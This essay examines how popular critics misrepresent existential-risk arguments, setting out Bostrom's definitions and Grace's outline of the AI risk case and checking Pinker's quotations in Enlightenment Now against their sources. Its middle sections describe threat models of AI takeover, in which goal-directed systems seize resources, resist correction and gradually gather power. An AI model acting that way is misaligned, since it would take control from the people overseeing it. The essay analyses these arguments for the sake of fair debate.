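# Straw-manning of existential-risk arguments in popular writing, and how to check for it

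## What existential-risk arguments say and what a straw man is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents often call people who warn of these risks "doomers". A more neutral word is "warners", meaning people who argue that a global catastrophe is likely enough to act on. Critics are people who dispute those warnings in writing for the general public. Many of their objections address what warners actually claim, but others attack a claim that no warner made. These are straw men, in which the critic distorts an opponent's claim or argument and then attacks the distorted version.

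To tell a straw man from a fair objection, a reader has to know what people who warn of existential risk claim. This takes some care because the key terms are ambiguous and the best-known argument has several steps.

### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly those people would fare. Car theft is a personal risk that the owner can endure. Genocide is a local risk that is also "terminal", Bostrom's word for damage that wipes out the victims or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

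This definition excludes many terrible outcomes. Bostrom's examples include a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable.

Existential risks include some outcomes short of extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, listed four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a dismal and irreparable form; and subsequent ruination, in which good prospects later come to nothing. A critic who shows that some people would survive a nuclear war has therefore answered a warning about extinction, but not a warning that civilisation would collapse and never recover.

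Bostrom also quoted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that explains why warners care so much about where the line falls. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He wrote that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was very much worse, because only that step would destroy all the rest of human history. Critics can reject this view, as many readers will, but those who miss it are likely to misdescribe what the warners want and why.

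"Global catastrophe" is the looser term. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) applied "global catastrophic risk" to anything that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, as wars and plagues already have. A disaster on that scale is a global catastrophe whether or not humanity recovers.

Writers on both sides use these terms loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that the AI executive Aidan Gomez, a critic, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns about these risks, seemed to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues suggest keeping "existential risk" for extinction alone, which is narrower than Bostrom's usage. A difference in terms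 between a critic and someone who warns of the risk is therefore little evidence of a straw man unless the two also had different outcomes in mind.

### Possible, likely, near, certain

Popular pieces also run together four claims about how a catastrophe stands to the future. They call for different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | An AI system could wipe out humanity. | A reason why no AI system could do so |
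| Likely | If people build such systems, they will probably wipe out humanity. | Evidence that the probability is low |
| Near | It will happen within ten years. | Evidence that the technology is further off |
| Certain | Nothing can prevent it. | One credible way for things to go well |

The claim that an existential catastrophe is certain is the easiest to refute, so critics in a hurry are tempted to attack it. Refuting it does not weaken the claim that a catastrophe is possible.

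Someone who calls an outcome a risk is making a fairly weak claim. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom held that a risk exists whenever there is some subjective probability of a bad outcome, given what people know at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test. Some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the outcome out beforehand. A bill in the 117th U.S. Congress likewise defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" by how severe the consequences could be, and allowed for "varying likelihood".

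Mere possibility is a weak reason to act, so people who warn of existential risk generally need to show that the probability is high enough to justify action. How high that is depends on the stakes. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the example of a cave that may or may not hold a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell, and it makes sense to stay out if the expected harm outweighs the possible gain from going in. In the same paper, Bostrom reported that people who had studied the matter typically put the total existential risk for this century, from all causes, at 10 to 20 per cent, and he conceded that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgment. Critics can attack those figures as guesswork, but they change the claim if they present it as a prophecy of certain doom.

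The word "near" can also mislead, because a disaster can happen quickly without happening soon. Someone who warns about AI may think a takeover would be over within days once it began, but have no opinion on whether it would begin in five years or in eighty.

Critics can also create a position that nobody holds by combining the views of several people. *The straw man fallacy* (Walton, 1996) quotes an 1847 passage in which the logician Augustus De Morgan describes a disputant who takes one premise from some members of a party and another premise from other members, then attributes the resulting conclusion to the whole party. Suppose one person who warns about AI thinks that superhuman AI is ten years away but manageable, and another thinks that it would surely kill us but is a century away. The statement "they believe AI will surely kill us within ten years" describes neither person's view.

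### The argument about AI

The AI warning is an argument with steps, and a critic can misstate any one of them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduced it to three premises. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Lightly reworded, the premises are:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, that is, to push towards some outcome.
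2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace gives reasons for each. Goal-directed systems are useful, so there is money in making them, and training may also produce them unintentionally. Some theorists also use "coherence arguments" to suggest that a system with partly consistent goals will tend to make itself more consistent.

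The second premise rests on the difficulty of giving a machine a good goal. Nobody knows how to make a system pursue what people value. Most goals would give a system some reason to seize resources, because resources help with nearly anything. A system that shared most but not all of our values might still produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. Even if developers found an acceptable goal, they would have no reliable way to instil it, because training may give the system a different one.

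Either of two scenarios is enough to support the third premise. A superhuman system might destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after a burst of self-improvement. Or such systems might gradually gather power and resources until people no longer controlled much.

Every premise is conditional and hedged, and none gives a date or requires a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. The hedges also compound. If "likely" and "probably" each mean 75 per cent and "very likely" means 90 per cent (invented figures, for illustration only), the chain gives 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 51 per cent. That is an alarming chance of a bad future by this route if people build the systems at all, but it is far from certainty.

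Grace wrote the outline in order to attack it, and some of the holes she lists are large. On the first premise, she points out that a system can tend towards an outcome without pursuing every means to it. A thermostat does this, and so might a much cleverer machine that tidies a house using a huge set of fixed responses. On the second, she asks how close to human values is close enough. The fear that a small omission would ruin everything reminds her of a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. Systems that learn faces from examples hardly ever make that mistake, and they might learn values equally well. On the third, she doubts that intelligence always wins, since elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. She also rewrites the whole argument with "corporations" in place of AI systems. This version looks about as sound as the original, yet hardly anyone thinks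 corporations will end the human race, so people making the original argument need to specify what makes AI different.

She concludes that AI is a reasonable concern as an existential risk, but she cannot see how anyone would come to think the disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

This makes the outline a fair standard for both sides. Warners have little reason to complain that a friend has padded the case, and critics can see which step they need to refute. Grace gave reasons for each premise and conceded that the worry has substance, so she is unlikely to have written a deliberately weak version. She drew the outline from conversations and general reading, so it represents a common line of thought. When a critic names a particular warner, that warner's own text takes precedence. Some of Grace's objections also depend on what AI systems were like in August 2022, so those objections, unlike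 the premises, need rechecking.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, give their own reconstruction of the argument. As in Grace's, people cannot specify exactly what they want, and a system with almost any goal will act to preserve itself and gather resources, so it will resist correction. But their version relies on an "intelligence explosion", in which a system repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. In Grace's outline, that is only one of the ways to disaster. A critic who shows that no such explosion will occur therefore seriously weakens Swoboda and colleagues' version but leaves Grace's gradual route untouched. Whether the critic has missed the point depends on which version was under discussion.

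They also describe a different danger, in which people use AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen. Researchers have already shown that software built to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The objection that "AI has no desires" responds to Grace's argument, whether or not it succeeds, but it doesn't address this danger, which doesn't require AI to have goals of its own.

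### Straw man, weak man, hollow man

Textbooks once described only one kind of straw man. Walton sets out the usual three conditions, which he takes from Johnson and Blair: a critic attributes a position to someone, that person holds a different position, and the critic attacks the attributed position as if it were the person's own. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, reduce these to misrepresenting a position and using the misrepresentation in a refutation, so a careless summary that isn't used to refute anything is not a straw man.

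*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives a small example. One philosopher reports that many people want to amend an expensive system of job interviews. Another replies that abandoning the system completely would be undesirable, so the suggestion must fail. The reply has replaced "amend" with "abandon". This invented sentence distorts the AI argument in the same way: "Doomers think that a clever enough computer is bound to wake up, decide that it hates us and wipe us out." It adds the waking up and the hatred, and it replaces "likely" with "bound to". The obvious retort, that machines have no feelings, is a good reply to the invented sentence but is irrelevant to Grace's premises.

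In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Talisse and Aikin argued that there is another kind. As Ribeiro summarises it in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), a writer can misrepresent the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. This is now called the weak man, where the critic treats a real but weak argument as the best the other side has. An invented example is "A man at a protest told me he fears AI because of the *Terminator* films, and for that we are supposed to halt an industry." This would be a weak man even if the man existed and was quoted accurately. Skeptic Ink's *the use and misuse of straw men in argumentation* (2014) observes that "straw man" is a slightly odd name here, since nobody made the weak argument in order to knock it down, and that the wrong is against the opposition in general. A critic can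 also do this to one person's case. If someone gives three independent reasons for a warning and the critic refutes only the weakest, the other two remain unanswered.

Aikin and Casey add the hollow man, in which the critic invents a silly position and attributes it to opponents described too vaguely to identify. The telltale phrase is "some say". A hollow man of the AI argument might read, "Some say we should smash every laptop before it kills us."

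Aikin and Casey think distortion, selection and invention become fallacies only when someone uses them to end a discussion too early and to make the other side look too incompetent to deserve a hearing. A music teacher who tells a pupil that he sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to good purpose, and logic textbooks are full of bad arguments that no one ever made. In the invented example, including the protester does a good deal of damage if the article stops with him, but none if it goes on to discuss the stronger arguments.

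### Simplification and disagreement

A newspaper column has no room for an opponent's whole argument, so whether a summary is fair depends on what it leaves out. Walton links many straw men to the fallacy of *secundum quid*, the neglect of qualifications. A speaker says that something is generally true, the critic reports the claim as always true, and a single exception then seems to refute it. For example, one counterexample would refute "all advanced AI systems pursue goals" but not Grace's first premise, that "any given system is likely to pursue goals." The summary "warners fear that very capable AI could end up with harmful goals and that people might fail to stop it" omits nearly all of Grace's reasoning but is honest, because it keeps the conditions and hedges that a refutation would have to address.

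Disagreement can look harsh and still be fair. *Calamity Theory* is a book critical of existential-risk thinking as a whole. Its first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, opens by objecting that Bostrom's 2002 paper sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and then quotes his definition exactly. The chapter's summary of the definition mentions extinction and omits permanent loss of potential, but the full definition appears just above it, and the complaint about mass suffering that falls below the bar holds despite the omission. Bostrom might reply that he never called such suffering acceptable, which would continue an argument between people who understand each other.

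Swoboda and colleagues quote another case, a 2024 interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She reported Geoffrey Hinton and others as saying that AI systems *could* get out of control and destroy humanity, and called this "very unlikely and speculative". Because she kept the "could", the claim she reports is only that this might happen. It could be true even if she is right that it is very unlikely, so the remaining disagreement is over how small a chance deserves attention.

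### The order of checks

A reader cannot spot a straw man from the critic's text alone, because the critic's reasoning may be valid even if it starts from a false report of someone's view. In *Straw Man Arguments*, Aikin and Casey argue that straw-manning has no logical form of its own because it is argument about other arguments. In *Straw man*, Aikin and Casey (2017) conclude that the only way to detect the misrepresentation is to know the correct version. This section therefore presents the existential-risk arguments first.

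1. Find the original text, in the version the critic cites. Bostrom worded his definition differently in 2002 and in 2013, and the wording that counts is the one under attack.
2. Compare the words. Walton treats a speaker's exact words, in their proper context, as the ultimate evidence of the speaker's position.
3. Compare the claim. Accurate words can still mislead if the critic leaves out the sentences around them, which is the complaint some readers have made about Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*. This is also the place to ask whether "possible" has become "certain".
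4. Ask who holds it. If the critic names nobody, look for someone who does hold the view, and for how much of the warners' case depends on that person. The answer can embarrass the warners, some of whom may defend a modest claim under pressure and a bold one at other times (the "motte-and-bailey" manoeuvre), or have friends who credit them with better arguments than they made.
5. Ask whether the difference affects the critic's conclusion. If the objection works equally well against the real claim, the critic has made an error that deserves correction, and the objection stands.

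This invented passage shows how the checks work: "Nick Bostrom predicts that a computer will turn the solar system into a calculator. But computers only do what we tell them." In his 2002 paper, under the heading "Badly programmed superintelligence", Bostrom wrote that we "might make a mistake" in choosing the goals of a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it complies by converting all the matter within reach into computing equipment. The invented passage turns this possibility, which Bostrom does believe in, into a prediction. It also leaves out that the machine does exactly what its user told it to do. This omission matters because the critic's retort describes the danger but offers it as reassurance. If the critic had objected instead that no machine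 could ever gain that much power, the word "predicts" would still have been wrong, but the objection would have applied to Bostrom's actual claim.

When a text can be read two ways and its author is not there to explain, Walton would give the author the benefit of the doubt. Ambiguous sentences in a critic's article deserve the same treatment. When there is too little evidence to establish what someone's position was, Walton recommends a conditional verdict, such as "if the person warning of the risk meant this, the critic has misrepresented it."

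## Checking a quotation against its source

A quotation is the easiest part of a critic's article to check, because a reader can usually find the source and compare the exact words. It is also the part readers are most inclined to trust, because quotation marks look like proof. At best, a quotation shows that somebody once used those words. The speaker may have been talking about something else, or may have withdrawn the statement in the next paragraph.

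One dispute over quotations is unusually well documented. In a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018) on "existential threats", the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many warnings of catastrophe are overblown and that the warnings themselves do harm. Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, went through part of the chapter sentence by sentence, traced Pinker's sources and wrote to some of the people behind them. Torres (2019) summarized the critique in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, an article for the online magazine Salon. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* gives the longer version and reprints Pinker's text so readers can follow along. Pinker replied in an email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, *Why Evolution Is True*.

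### Finding and reading the original

The first thing to check is the critic's own note. If it begins with "Quoted in", the critic copied the line from somebody else and may never have seen the original page. Pinker's note for a line by Eric Zencey begins this way and cites a 2015 article by Ronald Bailey in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Bailey gave no source, so Torres had to write to Zencey to learn that the line came from a 1988 essay.

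The chain of citations can be longer. Pinker's chapter also quotes an environmental communicator, Elin Kelsey, for the claim that a quarter of Australian children believe the world will end before they get older. According to the *Detailed Critique*, Pinker's note leads to a website, the website to a paper, and the paper to a report on children's fears. Anyone along the chain can drop a qualification, so the report is the document to compare with the claim.

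When a note doesn't lead to the source, the next step is to search for the quoted words. A run of five to eight unusual words inside quotation marks works best, and the opening words are often a poor choice. Zencey's line begins "There is seduction" in Pinker's book but "There is a seduction" in a later article by Bailey, so an exact search for either opening would miss the other. A search for "no small measure of poignance", from the end of the line, would find both.

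Google Books and the Internet Archive let readers search scanned pages of books. Google often shows only a line or two around each result, which is too little to check a quotation in context, so the whole page is worth getting from a library. Scanning software misreads letters, especially in old type, so a reader whose search fails can try a second phrase and then the index. Page numbers also differ between hardback and paperback. Databases such as JSTOR hold images of the printed pages of old magazines and journals.

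Web pages change, but the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many of them. The copy to use is the last one saved before the critic wrote. The date at the top of a page can be misleading. The historian Kai Bird's website, for example, shows an August 2018 date above one of his book reviews and the newspaper's date, two years earlier, below it. A second copy from another site can help confirm the wording. Nukewatch's *Almighty*, a page about the book Bird reviewed, reprints the end of his review. That passage matches Bird's copy, but the rest of the review remains unconfirmed.

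If a search doesn't find the quotation, the finding is "untraced". Whoever prints a quotation ought to say where it came from, and readers need not rely on it until they do. A failed search is not enough to call the quotation a fabrication, because a sentence missing from one edition of a book may be in another edition or in a speech.

A reader can check a quotation by comparing it word by word with the original, noting any brackets, ellipses and where the critic starts and stops quoting. It also helps to read the paragraphs before and after the quoted passage, and the end of the piece, where writers often say what they think. A "this" or "these" near the start of a quotation is a warning sign, because it refers to something the critic may have left out.

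An exact quotation can easily reverse a writer's meaning. In *Enlightenment Wars*, an essay on the reception of his book, Pinker wrote that he would "resist the temptation to correct errors". A hostile critic could quote that as an admission that he leaves his own mistakes uncorrected. In the essay, the phrase follows a passage about his critics and begins a list that continues with settling scores, so he almost certainly meant their errors.

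How a critic uses a quotation matters as much as whether it is accurate. The critic may quote someone as evidence for a fact, as a holder of the view under attack, as an example of an attitude, or simply because the sentence is well written. Someone quoted as evidence has to know the facts, and someone quoted as holding a view has to hold it, but the source matters much less when the quotation is there for its style. One way to tell how a quotation is being used is to remove it and see what the argument loses.

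The last step is to ask the author, if possible. "What did you mean by this sentence?" is a better question than "Didn't you mean this?", since people tend to agree with a reasonable summary. The reply is only evidence, because it comes years later from someone who may have changed their mind or come to regret the phrase. If the reply conflicts with the text, Walton's rule about exact words favours the text.

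### Eric Zencey on the seduction of doom

Pinker quotes "the engineer Eric Zencey" at the end of a paragraph that lists psychics, televangelists, "nut cults" and men with sandwich boards, then Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and Hollywood's end-of-the-world films. Zencey observed that "There is seduction in apocalyptic thinking" and that life in the Last Days takes on "historical meaning and no small measure of poignance". Pinker's next paragraph begins by warning that scientists and technologists are not immune.

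Zencey was a political economist, not an engineer. In his 1988 essay "Apocalypse and Ecology", published in *The North American Review*, he recalled once looking forward to a "coming transcendence of industrial society", a kind of redemption that would bring decentralised power and an economy running on renewable fuels. He told Torres that the quotation was "accurate but taken completely out of context" and that it had "bedeviled" him because too many people used it to make him seem opposed to the idea that an ecological apocalypse is coming. Torres concluded that Bailey had used the line to mean the opposite of what Zencey intended and that Pinker had borrowed it from Bailey.

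"The opposite" goes too far, because Zencey did write that doom is seductive, as Pinker quoted him. In his reply on *Why Evolution Is True*, Pinker said that Zencey, a longtime correspondent, had told him, "I did caution about the narcissistic seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking." Zencey had added "that doesn't make it wrong", and Pinker agreed. Pinker thinks Zencey is mistaken about an approaching apocalypse because Zencey underrates human innovation, but he had covered that in his chapter on the environment and saw no need to argue the point here. He said he had credited Zencey only with the view that apocalyptic fears are seductive, and that Zencey deserved the credit.

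Zencey's essay gives Pinker some support. Bailey (2017), in *Apocalypse Abuse and 'Climate Doomism'*, quotes the essay's next sentence, an unflattering diagnosis in which Zencey wrote that apocalypticism "fulfills a desire to escape the flow of real and ordinary time". Ball (2026), in *from ecomodernist utopia apocalypse*, excerpts another essay that says Zencey described a "resentment that longs for a revenge", but that essay names no source, so it is only a lead.

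Zencey also conceded in his email to Torres that readers of the essay might think he "wasn't sufficiently apocalyptic". His only defense was that in 1988 people knew far less about how fast ecological problems would close in. So he half expected readers of the whole essay to find it too calm, and his complaint seems to be at least partly about how a sentence from 1988 made him look thirty years later. He has since died, so nobody can ask him which of his two correspondents understood him better. The two emails don't conflict, though, since he thought both that apocalyptic thinking was seductive and that the danger was real.

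Pinker's wording therefore matches the source, apart from an "a". The label "engineer" is wrong, and his reply doesn't address it. His handling of context was worse. He left out that Zencey was an environmentalist describing a temptation he had felt himself. Readers who reach the line after a list of cults and monsters will probably imagine a detached technical man who thinks the people giving warnings are vain. The line does support the one claim that Pinker says he wanted it to support. Introducing Zencey as someone who took the ecological danger seriously would have made the quotation fairer and more persuasive.

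### Kai Bird on being "screwed"

Pinker argued that people have a limited capacity for anxiety and that adding exotic scenarios to the list of dangers wastes it. He said the "greatest danger of all" is that people will come to think, in the words of "a recent New York Times article": "These grim facts should lead any reasonable person to conclude that humanity is screwed." If humanity is screwed, he asked, why give up fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons policies?

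The sentence comes from *How to Keep an Atomic Bomb From Being Smuggled Into New York* (Bird, 2016), a review of Dan Zak's *Almighty*, which is about three peace activists who broke into an American uranium plant in 2012. "These grim facts" refers to the previous paragraph, where Bird counted some 16,000 nuclear warheads in nine countries and named four nuclear-armed states that, he wrote, refuse to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The review does not discuss AI, engineered viruses or long lists of possible dooms. Pinker quoted the words exactly but did not tell his readers what they were about, and Torres was right to point this out.

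Torres also claimed that the sentence, in context, "doesn't mean that there's no hope". The review makes this harder to accept. Bird thought it likely that somebody would use nuclear weapons again, probably soon, and called it "certain to happen if we learn to live with the bomb". He expected activists like these to keep protesting, but then wrote, "But truly, it seems hopeless", and ended with Kurt Vonnegut's "So it goes."

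A reader could reasonably take Bird for a fatalist, but the use of one nuclear weapon falls far short of the end of humanity, and he may have meant that the campaign against complacency was hopeless. When Torres wrote to him, Bird answered, "I didn't mean to say Armageddon is inevitable", though he thought nuclear weapons would more likely than not be used. This reply supports Torres, but an open question would have produced better evidence. Torres had sent Bird a summary of what he supposedly meant, next to an account of how Pinker used the line, and Bird agreed with the summary.

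Pinker answered that he had woven some "pithy words" into an irreverent transition to introduce the subject of fatalism and its dangers. He had not claimed that the reviewer agreed with him about anything. He added ruefully that he should have followed his first editor's advice never to use irony, because some readers always miss it. The sentence is a fair example of fatalism, since Bird did write it and his last paragraph is in the same mood.

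Pinker also needed to show that exotic scenarios cause fatalism, and his passage implies this by moving from one to the other. But Bird's despair was about nuclear war, which Pinker's own chapter calls an "unmistakable" threat that will take immense effort to reduce, so Bird is not an example of someone whom far-fetched scenarios have driven to give up.

The quotation adds humor to Pinker's argument, but little of the argument depends on it. The chapter next cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey can't show that warnings cause this attitude, but it is at least evidence about more than one person.

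### Food under fusion-powered lights

The third case involves a citation rather than a quotation. Pinker wrote that anyone who entertains hypothetical disasters far in the future must also consider hypothetical advances that would let people survive them, such as "growing food under lights powered with nuclear fusion" or synthesising it in industrial plants. The note at the end of the sentence cites *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a book by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce about food supplies after a global catastrophe.

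According to the *Detailed Critique*, Denkenberger and Pearce considered growing food under artificial light and found it too inefficient and expensive, except for high-value products such as drugs. Denkenberger told Torres that he and Pearce never mentioned fusion, because they were discussing only existing technology.

Pinker called the objection pedantic. He replied that he had not said anybody endorsed the scenario and that he had made it far-fetched on purpose. The note credited "the pair that thought up the idea", and adding fusion was consistent with their finding that current sources of electricity would not be enough.

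He is right that a careful reader won't mistake a "hypothetical advance" for a plan. But a bare note doesn't show whether the source is cited as proof, as credit or as further reading, and many readers will assume that two specialists in disaster food vouch for the sentence. It is also odd to credit people with an idea they examined and rejected. A few more words in the note would have avoided the problem. Pinker didn't try to refute Denkenberger and Pearce, so this was loose citation and not a straw man.

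Pinker's use of the book seems to me more misleading than the fusion. Denkenberger and Pearce asked what people could do with the tools they have now, but Pinker cited them to suggest that future inventions will deal with disasters in the distant future. Denkenberger works on the problem because he thinks it may arrive fairly soon. His organisation, ALLFED, puts the chance of a complete loss of food production capability this century at 10 per cent. He also told Torres that Pinker's chapter was too dismissive of the risks from technology, but that is a disagreement with the chapter and has no bearing on the note.

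Torres found a second doubtful note nearby. Pinker wrote that people tend to overestimate small risks because of the "availability" and "negativity" biases, the habits of overrating what comes easily to mind and what is bad. He cites six pages of his earlier book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, but Torres reports that neither bias appears on them. Anyone who repeats this check should use the same edition and look for the idea as well as the names. In the note, Pinker describes those pages as being about overestimating the probability of extreme risks, which he could have discussed without using either term.

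### Pinker's general defence

Apart from the separate replies, Pinker offered a principle. Torres, he wrote, had shown only that some of the people he quoted disagree with him. "OK, but so what?" The quotations were "apt sayings, not empirical summaries or even attributions of positions", and he could as easily have paraphrased them and left the authors uncredited. He admitted one scholarly error, the spelling "Center" in the name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and said that he had corrected it in a later printing. (He also accused Torres of protecting a career and defended his listing of the AI researcher Stuart Russell as a sceptic, which are separate disputes.)

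A writer may borrow a good sentence from anyone, including an opponent. A commenter on *Why Evolution Is True* defended this principle better than Pinker did, by comparing such quotations to a lawyer's use of an admission by the opposing party at a trial. But an admission is powerful because it comes from the other side, so the jury has to know which side the witness is on. Pinker's readers did not know that Zencey was on the other side.

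Pinker chose to name Zencey, give him a profession and write that he "has observed" something. These details give the sentence more weight than an uncredited paraphrase would have, so a writer who uses them has to get the person right.

The defence answers the most serious charge, because Pinker did not attribute to Zencey or Bird the view that catastrophe is unlikely, or attack either of them for a position they never held. But it does not answer the smaller charge that he gave readers too little information to judge the quotations.

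### Torres's own quotations

The accuser's quotations need the same checks. Torres's Salon article opens with a verdict from the historian David Bell, who wrote that Pinker's book uses "selective data, dubious history" and contempt for intellectuals. The quoted words match Bell's original piece in The Nation, *Waiting for Steven Pinker's Enlightenment*. Torres left out Bell's preceding remark that the book "would have its uses" if Pinker had simply made certain points. The omission doesn't misrepresent Bell, because he concluded that the book does more harm than good.

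Torres's quotation of Bird is worse. In the Salon article the sentence begins "these grim facts [about different doomsday scenarios]". Torres added the bracketed words, which Pinker did not print, and Bird's facts were about nuclear arsenals. Torres presumably meant them as shorthand for how the sentence reads in Pinker's chapter, but that was the point in dispute, and a Salon reader could easily think Pinker had added them. Nukewatch also inserted a bracket into Bird's review, to explain that "the Y-12 protest" was the break-in by Sister Megan Rice and her friends. That bracket is legitimate because it clarifies what Bird was referring to without changing his meaning.

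The Salon article also cuts Pinker's sentence about food short, ending the quotation at "nuclear fusion" with a full stop and no ellipsis. Pinker's sentence went on to mention food from industrial plants, and his note comes after that. Readers of the short version therefore can't tell that the note might apply to the second example as much as to the first. The long version has neither fault. Torres later told Coyne's readers that the Salon piece was essentially an attempt to get people to read the long version, which is another reason to cite the long one.

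Despite these slips, Torres's main findings about the sources are correct. But they cover only a few passages, and others have drawn larger conclusions from these findings. For example, Haggstrom (2019) titled a blog post recommending the Salon article *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*. Torres picked the passages for their faults, so they can't show how common such faults are in the rest of the book.

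Readers sympathetic to Torres's cause discussed the critique in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*. One praised the work of tracing the quotations. Another called Pinker's chapter "an extremely bad interlude in an otherwise excellent book" but found Torres's draft sprawling, and wanted a short, temperate list of the chapter's worst mistakes that someone could present to Pinker.

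### Stephen Schneider and where a quotation stops

A much-quoted remark about climate change shows how much a quotation's meaning can depend on its last few words. Bailey writes that in 1989 the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider "notoriously argued" that "We have to offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". A critic who stopped there would make Schneider appear to recommend that scientists frighten the public and hide what they don't know.

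Bailey quotes more of the passage. Schneider goes on to call this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. He says each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and ends, "I hope that means being both." With these sentences included, the remark describes a conflict between two demands and a hope of meeting both. Bailey has been attacking what he calls "apocalypse abuse" since the 1990s and had a motive to cut the ending, but he kept it and used it fairly. His next sentence suggests that the journalist David Wallace-Wells, who wrote a very bleak magazine article on the climate, had got the balance badly wrong.

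The ending only partly clears Schneider, because it is hard to be honest while making little mention of one's doubts. A critic who has quoted the whole remark can still challenge him on this.

Even Bailey's longer version seems to start too late. Schneider calls the bind "double", but the preceding lines contain only one demand, the need to be effective. The other was presumably in an earlier sentence, and it affects whether "We have to" reads as Schneider's own advice or as his description of what publicity requires. Bailey gives a year but no publication, so the next step is to search for "double ethical bind" and read what comes before it. Until then, the verdict should be conditional, as Walton recommends. If Schneider had just set out a scientist's duty to tell the whole truth, a fair quotation has to begin with that duty.

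## Checking claims about what experts believe

"Experts are not worried" is a claim about many people, so one quotation cannot settle it. Writers usually support it with a list of names or a survey. To check a list, a reader needs each person's own statement, preferably one made before the critic drew up the list. Checking a survey requires the exact question, the answer options, who was invited and what share replied.

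The most common mistake is to confuse timing with danger. An expert may think that a machine with human-level intelligence is sixty years away and still fear it. Surveys have asked about the two separately since at least 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would match adult human intelligence, and also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered his second question called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

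### Stuart Russell on a list of sceptics

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker listed AI experts who he said were publicly sceptical of the danger from advanced AI, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Torres objected that Russell does worry about it.

Russell had already stated his position in 2016, more than a year before Pinker's book came out, in an MIT Technology Review article written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Their article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, traced the danger to "the unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who gave it its objectives. They added that nobody had solved this problem since the mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in 1960.

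Russell's later actions fit the 2016 article. His book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, was treated by Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) as proof that top scientists now take AI safety seriously. The magazine Skeptic lists him as a signatory of a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Pinker could not have known about either in 2018, so only the 2016 article counts against him.

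Pinker defended the listing in his email to Why Evolution Is True. He conceded that Russell worries about "poorly designed" systems, but pointed out that in the same piece Russell wrote "there are reasons for optimism" and gave five ways people would manage the risks. These looked to Pinker like reasons to think the fears were ill-conceived in the first place.

Pinker may be right about that, but the conclusion is his, not Russell's. Someone who expects people to solve a problem because they are working on it has not called the problem imaginary. By that standard, most people who warn about existential risks would count as sceptics too. Torres's *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter* describes the usual view among scholars of existential risk, which is that these threats are problems to solve. Pinker also undermines his own list of sceptics when he accuses Russell,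 in an email, of "a two-step common among AI-fear-sowers", since someone who sows fear of AI is hardly a sceptic about its dangers.

Pinker was answering a warning about danger, and on that subject he was wrong to list Russell as "sceptical". The listing would be accurate if the word meant doubtful that superintelligence is near, since Russell told a pollster in 2016 that it was more than 25 years away. An email to Russell would have prevented the mistake. Torres infers from the book's preface that Pinker consulted no scholars of existential risk.

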